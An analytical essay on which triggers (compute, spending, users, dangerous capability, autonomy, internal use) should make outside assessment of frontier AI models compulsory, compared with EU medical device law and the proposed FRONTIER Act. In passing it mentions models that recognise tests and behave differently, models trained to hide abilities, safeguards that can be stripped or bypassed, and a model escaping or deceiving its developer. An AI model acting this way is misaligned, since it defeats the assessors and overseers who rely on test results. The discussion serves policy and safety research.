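Medical device law has no equivalent of a compute threshold, because a device's class does not depend on the effort that went into making it. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the case for using compute. Compute correlates strongly with capability for a given type of model, and it is fairly easy to define and measure. A compute threshold also exempts small developers automatically, because the largest training runs are so expensive.

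Training compute is harder to measure than it sounds. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, list questions that a law would have to settle, such as whether to count the compute used to generate artificial training data or to restart a failed run. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for its final training run, 3 × 10^25 to have another model write training data, and 2 × 10^25 on versions it abandons. The model is 20% below the American threshold of 10^26 if only the final run counts, and 30% above it if all three uses count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could hide large parts of their work if repeated work and abandoned versions were left out.

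The developer also reports the compute figure. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no jurisdiction the paper examined has an independent technical way to verify that figure. The developer's report therefore determines whether anyone checks its other claims, as happens when a manufacturer classifies its own medical software as class I.

A developer can stay below the compute threshold without lying. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes several ways to make a model more capable with less training compute, such as training a small model to imitate a larger one (distillation) or giving the finished model more compute when it answers, so that it can reason for longer. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the existing regimes it compares attaches duties to this later use of compute. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from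 2024, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think it would almost certainly have escaped the threshold in SB 1047, the bill that California's governor vetoed that year. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) suggests a second, lower threshold of perhaps 10^24 operations for models trained to benefit from long reasoning, but notes that this would make the rules more complicated.

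The threshold will also cover more and more ordinary models. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, notes that no model on the market had passed 10^26 operations when the Biden administration chose that figure in 2023. The research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July, would let an official raise the threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build a dangerous model with a tenth of the compute, the official could not bring it under the Act by changing the threshold.

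Experts disagree about compute thresholds. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds some in favour, some against, and others willing to accept them alongside more direct measures of risk. The best-supported use of these thresholds is as a first filter, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also suggests.

### Revenue and spending

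Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate large developers than particular models, for instance by setting a threshold for yearly spending on AI research or computing. Company accounts are easier to check than training runs, and rules for a whole company also cover its unreleased models and its security. But medical device law doesn't classify products by the size of their maker, so a heart valve is in class III whether a start-up or a multinational makes it.

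The FRONTIER Act sets thresholds for both compute and money. A developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would count as "large" if, over the previous 36 months, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. It would then need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework. At $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it would count as "very large", and a licensed organisation would also have to judge whether its safeguards were adequate. The bill includes the figures of affiliated companies, so a developer could not avoid the thresholds by splitting itself up.

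However, a laboratory that spent $20 billion of its investors' money and had no revenue would fall outside both tiers, even if its models were as capable as anyone's. A threshold based on spending alone would cover that laboratory, but neither the tiers nor a spending threshold would cover a small company that cheaply distilled a powerful model. Money is a good guide to who can afford an assessment, but a rich company's certification of its own model is not obviously less reliable than a poor one's.

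### Number of users

The EU already gives some weight to a model's reach. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that market impact is one of the criteria the Commission considers when deciding whether a model poses systemic risk, and that the AI Act presumes this impact is high once the model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. In *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, Soder and Oueslati (2025) note that the EU's Digital Services Act subjects very large online platforms to outside scrutiny every year. In medical device law, by contrast, the number of patients does not affect a device's class.

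The number of users matters because a rare mistake harms more people when a model is widely used. If 230 million people asked a chatbot about their health each week and it dangerously misled one in a million, 230 people would be affected every week. But a large audience is also more likely to notice some faults, as users did when ChatGPT began to flatter them. A model could also be dangerous even though it has few users. One that could help design a virus might have only a few dozen. Nobody can reliably count the users of a model whose weights are public, and a developer that supplies other companies may not know how many people use their products. User numbers are therefore more useful for deciding how closely to watch for everyday harms than for finding models that pose catastrophic risks.

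### Severe harm and hidden faults

Severity of harm is the trigger with the clearest medical counterpart, since Rule 11 puts software in class III if decisions based on it may cause death or irreversible harm. Severe harm is a reason to check a model beforehand because a recall cannot undo deaths that have already occurred, and a developer cannot pay damages larger than its assets.

But a severity test applied literally to general-purpose models would cover nearly all of them, because almost any chatbot could contribute to someone's death. COCIR criticized Rule 11 for considering severity without probability, and that criticism applies even more strongly to these models. The FRONTIER Act and the state laws count only a few kinds of large-scale incident, so they leave out a chatbot that contributes to the deaths of individual users in separate incidents. The developer also estimates the likelihood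 of a large-scale incident, and can keep that estimate low by assuming that its safeguards will work. Legislators can use severity to decide which harms justify an assessment, but somebody still has to find out whether a particular model could cause them.

Hidden faults are a strong reason for outside assessment, but no law on frontier models uses them as a trigger. They also do not decide a medical device's class, although they explain much of what went wrong with symptom checkers. A regulator could roughly measure how hidden a model's faults are by asking who would notice a fault, how soon, and whether they could trace it to the model. A user notices at once if a coding assistant writes a program that crashes, but a subtle security flaw may go unnoticed until an attacker finds it a year later. A developer could try to avoid this trigger by promising to monitor its product, so the assessor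 would need to check that the monitoring works. The trigger would also cover many harmless products, because some hidden faults, such as a clumsy translation that nobody rereads, do not matter much.

### Dangerous capabilities

A model that can help someone make a biological weapon should be assessed by outsiders, whatever its size. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, partly agrees. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) says that outside assessments become particularly valuable when a model approaches or reaches a capability threshold, while a lighter check may be enough for models far below it. But the forum wants developers to decide when to seek outside assessment.

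The obvious way to measure a model's capability is to test it, but a developer that runs the test also controls whether outside assessment is triggered. It could use weak tests, or raise the threshold as a model approaches it. Requiring assessment when the threshold is "reached or not ruled out" would help, because a developer could no longer avoid assessment with an inconclusive test. The nearest medical counterpart is the temporary "airlock" class that Britain considered for software with unclear risks.

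No test can prove that a model will never do something, so requiring developers to rule out a capability can demand too much. The standard would have to be more modest, for instance that competent testers with enough time and the safety filters off could not get significant help from the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a more fundamental objection: experts still dispute which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. They also expect such properties to emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. These are good reasons not to make capability the only trigger for outside assessment, and equally good reasons not to trust a developer that says it has found no dangerous properties.

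Maldonado supports a capability-based definition that a federal agency would update. The EU already has a version of this. According to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), the European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk because its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, even if its training compute is below the threshold.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could use this power on ESM3, a protein-design model that falls below the compute threshold. The AI Act's criteria expressly mention biological sequences. The American laws would be harder to apply, because they cover only "foundation models", which developers design for general use and train on broad data. A specialised biology model may not meet that definition, however much compute was used to train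 it. Brundage and colleagues see the same gap in their own definition of frontier AI and suggest adding separate thresholds for particular fields of risk.

### Safety that depends on safeguards

Some models can do dangerous things, and their developers rely on filters, refusal training and account monitoring to stop them from doing so. An assessor can measure this reliance by testing the model with the safeguards on and off. If the model gives dangerous help only when the safeguards are off, its safety depends on how hard they are to get around.

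When a developer designs both a new safeguard and the test of it, a blind spot in one may recur in the other. The Frontier Model Forum lists novel safeguards as another case where outside assessment is particularly useful. Medical law is faintly similar, since notified bodies consider a technology's novelty when choosing which files to examine.

A developer might claim that others have already tested a safeguard, even though they tested it on a different model. If the model's weights are public, users can also retrain it to remove its refusals. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues suggest evaluating some closed models as if their weights were public, since a thief might leak them. Assessors who assume this should give very little credit to safeguards that depend on the developer's servers.

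### Open-ended use and autonomy

The lack of a fixed purpose is the main reason medical classification does not work for general-purpose models, but it is a poor criterion for compulsory assessment. It would require outside assessment of every small chatbot and exempt specialised biology models. A developer could also gain an exemption by declaring a narrow purpose without restricting the model to it.

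Autonomy is a more useful criterion. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues for regulating agents according to how autonomously they operate. In medicine, both the FDA's discussion paper and COCIR's proposal treat software as riskier if nobody reviews its output before it takes effect. A regulator could look at what an agent has permission to do, how long it runs between reviews and whether its actions can be undone.

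The easiest way to evade a test based on autonomy is to have an employee click "approve" several hundred times an hour. Autonomy also depends more on the product than on the model. The same model may draft emails for one customer and move money for another, so the developer may not know how much autonomy customers give it. An agent that sorts holiday photographs without supervision has little need for a certified assessor, so autonomy should count only where the agent can reach something valuable or dangerous.

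### Models that recognise tests

Reassuring test results are less reliable when a model can recognise that it is being tested, a problem that ordinary medical devices don't have. But using this ability as a trigger for compulsory outside assessment would barely distinguish between models, because many leading models have it to some extent. It would also penalise developers for reporting it.

A model's ability to recognise tests makes more sense as a guide to how deep an assessment should go. If a model behaves differently in tests, an assessor who sees only its answers should not be allowed to clear it. The assessor would need records of real use or access to the model's internal workings. Thurnherr and colleagues add that people can deliberately train a model to hide particular abilities, so a developer could in principle arrange a good result.

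### Internal use

The duty to get a medical device assessed begins when the maker wants to sell it. Under certain conditions, hospitals that make devices for their own patients are exempt from much of EU device law. Assessing frontier models only at release would miss incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, which came from models that OpenAI had not sold to anyone.

A regulator could treat internal use as starting when a model first gets access to the internet, company code or other real systems. The regulator would need access logs to check this, and a developer could call months of ordinary work an "experiment". But if every saved version of a model counted, assessors would have too many half-trained models to review, so a trigger based on access to real systems is more practical. The FRONTIER Act would cover internal use by having licensed assessors examine its risks at very large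 developers and generally requiring large developers to report on those risks every three months.

### Past statements and secret evidence

A developer's past false statements are the most direct reason not to rely on what it says next. Notified bodies consider something similar, since makers must tell them about earlier refusals by other bodies. A regulator could count court findings, missed deadlines or missing reports, of which missing reports are the easiest to prove.

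This trigger may not distinguish much between companies. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years. If weakening or sidestepping a promise counted, all three would need assessment. Developers would also have a reason to promise less, and a new company would start with a clean record however careless it was. It would be better to count only false statements and failures to file reports the law requires. The FRONTIER Act prohibits knowingly false or misleading statements in a developer's reports on its models, but makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A similar exception would stop an honest mistake from triggering years of extra assessment.

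Secrecy is a strong reason to require outside assessment. Developers can often legitimately withhold the details of a test of whether a model can help make biological weapons, but then the public cannot check the conclusion. Medical device law solves this by letting notified bodies read confidential technical files. Brundage and colleagues report a trial of the same idea in AI, in which METR reviewed an unredacted safety document and could then comment publicly on whether the redactions in the published version were reasonable.

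A developer might label embarrassing results as dangerous to keep them secret. This would be less attractive if withholding evidence triggered an outside review. Only withholding evidence for a safety claim should trigger one, since every company has secrets unrelated to safety. If the evidence is classified, the assessor may have to be a government. Thurnherr and colleagues cite research on nine auditing regimes, which found that governments or government-appointed auditors tend to be more involved where risks are high and information is sensitive.

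### Three models under different rules

The choice of trigger can reverse the result. Consider three imaginary models:

- **A protein-design model.** A start-up trained it with 10^24 operations, and 300 laboratories use it. Nobody has established whether it could help make a virus more dangerous.
- **A popular chatbot.** It took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and has 300 million users. Its developer earns $20 billion a year and has spent $15 billion on AI in three years. Thorough tests without safety filters found no dangerous capabilities.
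- **A frontier model.** It took 5 × 10^26 operations to train and has two million users. Its developer earns $1 billion a year and has spent $12 billion on AI in three years. The developer cannot rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon.

The table shows whether each model or its developer would need an outside assessment. The last row is a staged rule explained below it.

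| Rule | Protein model | Chatbot | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 training operations | No | Yes | Yes |
| Annual revenue above $500 million | No | Yes | Yes |
| More than 100 million users | No | Yes | No |
| Dangerous capability not ruled out | Yes | No | Yes |
| Any one of these four features | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All four features together | No | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act: audit against the developer's own framework | No | Yes | Yes |
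| FRONTIER Act: judgement on whether safeguards are adequate | No | Yes | No |
| Staged rule | Yes, for biology only | Short check | Yes, in full |

Requiring a model to meet all the triggers for assessment risks missing the models legislators worry about, while requiring only one sends every model to the assessor. The FRONTIER Act awkwardly gives the most demanding assessment to a harmless chatbot because its developer is rich. A developer that has a frontier model and $3 billion in revenue over three years gets only a check on whether it follows its own rules, because the higher tier starts above $5 billion.

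A staged rule would use proxies to choose which models to check and reasons to decide how thoroughly to assess them. A regulator would first select a model if its compute or its developer's spending passed a threshold, or if its training data came from a listed dangerous field. An outsider would then check the developer's evidence that the model lacks dangerous capabilities. If the evidence held up, as with the chatbot, the process would stop. Otherwise, the model would need a full assessment, which would go deeper if its safety depended on untested safeguards, if it acted without review or if it could tell when it was being tested.

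The protein model would qualify for assessment because of its training data, and it needs a test of its abilities in biology rather than an audit of a large company. This is close to the field-by-field thresholds that Brundage and colleagues suggest. However, the list of dangerous fields would always lag behind research, and somebody would have to decide when an ordinary model had learned enough biology to be covered. The staged rule would also require a full assessment of most of today's leading models, since OpenAI itself has rated its GPT-6 Astra model "critical" for cybersecurity.

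The rule would not cover the chatbot's medical advice, which could still hurt many of its 300 million users. Covering it would require a separate trigger based on foreseeable medical use, and assessors who know medicine.

### Changes that should restart an assessment

The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to publish a new report after a "substantial modification", such as releasing a model's weights, letting customers fine-tune it or adding a new feature. The definition is partly circular, because a change counts only if it makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The bill therefore gives an official 180 days to write criteria. It would not automatically require a new outside assessment after each substantial modification.

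A simpler principle is to reassess a model when a change removes a fact on which the last finding depended.

| Change | Fact that may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| More training, or more compute per answer | The model lacked a dangerous ability | Capability tests |
| A relaxed filter, or public weights | Safeguards blocked dangerous help | Tests with the new or missing safeguards |
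| Access to a laboratory, bank account or company network | A person reviewed the model's actions | Tests of the whole product |
| An escape, or deception of the developer | Monitoring would catch misbehaviour | A review of the company's controls |
| A newly published way around the safeguards | Attackers did not know how to get past them | Safeguard tests, even though the model is the same |

An incident should count towards making outside assessment compulsory even if it hurt no one. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, points out that three of the four kinds of critical incident the Act defines, including loss of control of a model, need not involve any harm.

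Each updated model should be compared with the last version that an outsider assessed, because small changes can add up. Suppose a model must be reassessed if its success rate on a dangerous task rises by five percentage points. If each version were compared only with the one before it, a developer could make ten updates that each added three points and never trigger a review, although the rate would have risen by 30 points. Outsiders could also check for unannounced changes. Brundage and colleagues mention stampr-AI, an early attempt to detect from a model's responses whether the developer has changed it.

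### The case against compulsory assessment

Liability is one alternative to compulsory assessment. Developers who had to pay for the harm they caused would have a reason to use what they know about their models, and the law would not need to choose triggers or license assessors. California's SB 1047 would have created a duty of reasonable care and let the state's attorney general sue for damages. Liability could work well for ordinary harm if victims can trace it to the model. But a company worth $50 billion that caused $1 trillion of damage could pay for only 5% of it, so its owners would have too little reason to prevent the rest. Insurance could narrow that gap only if insurers were willing to cover such losses.

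Disclosure rules backed by penalties are less burdensome than compulsory outside assessment and can start sooner. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al.) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early may entrench bad policy, while waiting may leave people unprotected. This is a fair argument against detailed technical requirements today, and California's law is meant to produce evidence for later decisions. However, a penalty for false statements deters only developers who expect to be caught, and detecting skipped tests or unpublished results usually requires access to internal records.

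Others want the government to do the testing. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require powerful developers to submit models to the Department of Energy before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Outside assessment would still be compulsory, but the assessor would not be a private firm hoping for repeat business. The danger is that the government could use this power arbitrarily. ARI (2026) says the Trump administration is already regularly preventing the release of frontier models on "unspecified criteria", so developers cannot know what would satisfy it.

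The FRONTIER Act would set limits on that power. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could challenge either order. An assessor who found such a risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours. Private experts could therefore look for problems, while a public official would decide whether to suspend a model.

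Cost is a stronger objection for small companies than for large ones. Brundage and colleagues estimate that their most basic audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000. That is at most 0.06% of the budget of a developer spending $1 billion, but 6% to 12% of the money of a start-up with $5 million, which might abandon the product. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest that expert regulators could grant quick exemptions. Soder and Oueslati argue that compulsory assessment would help many small firms, because those that build on a giant supplier's model cannot force the supplier to prove that the model is safe. They would make assessment the default and exempt a developer that found no qualified assessor within four weeks. Both arguments can be right, since they mostly concern different small firms.

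A certificate can also make people less careful. Brundage and colleagues describe an "expectations gap" in finance, where the public thinks an audit guarantees there is no fraud, while auditors promise only reasonable assurance. They add that audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud. Compulsory assessment could make this worse by creating customers for assessors who do as little as possible. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock's warning that unlicensed auditors under that bill would compete to offer the "least bothersome audits". The FRONTIER Act would let the government revoke an assessor's licence if models it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless the assessor had warned of the problem. The threat of losing a licence is useful, though the government may act on it only after something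 has gone wrong.

Despite these objections, compulsory assessment is still justified where harm would exceed what the developer could pay and the evidence cannot be made public, because neither liability nor disclosure is adequate in those cases. The objections are strong reasons not to assess every model above a compute threshold, since many of those models will pose no unusual danger and assessing them would take assessors away from more important work.

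### Where the medical analogy breaks

A model that helps someone build a weapon is dangerous because it works, whereas medical devices usually cause harm by failing. Better performance generally counts in a device's favour when a notified body assesses it, but it may be the reason an assessor refuses to approve a frontier model. The assessor must also assume that some users will try to defeat the model's safeguards, whereas few patients try to make a symptom checker give the wrong result.

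The FRONTIER Act's test of whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk resembles the medical requirement that a device's benefits justify its risks, but the people at risk differ. With a device, the same patient generally receives the benefit and bears the risk. The victims of a virus engineered with a model's help may never have used the model, and an assessor cannot estimate their risk from a clinical trial.

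When Europe moved software out of class I, it already had safety requirements and mainly changed who checked them. An assessor could also compare a symptom checker's advice with the diagnosis a patient eventually received. Frontier AI has no agreed limits for most of its dangerous capabilities, and the catastrophes that assessment is meant to prevent are too rare to show which assessors are reliable. A legislator who copied the medical system today would be requiring certificates before setting the limits that assessors need to check.
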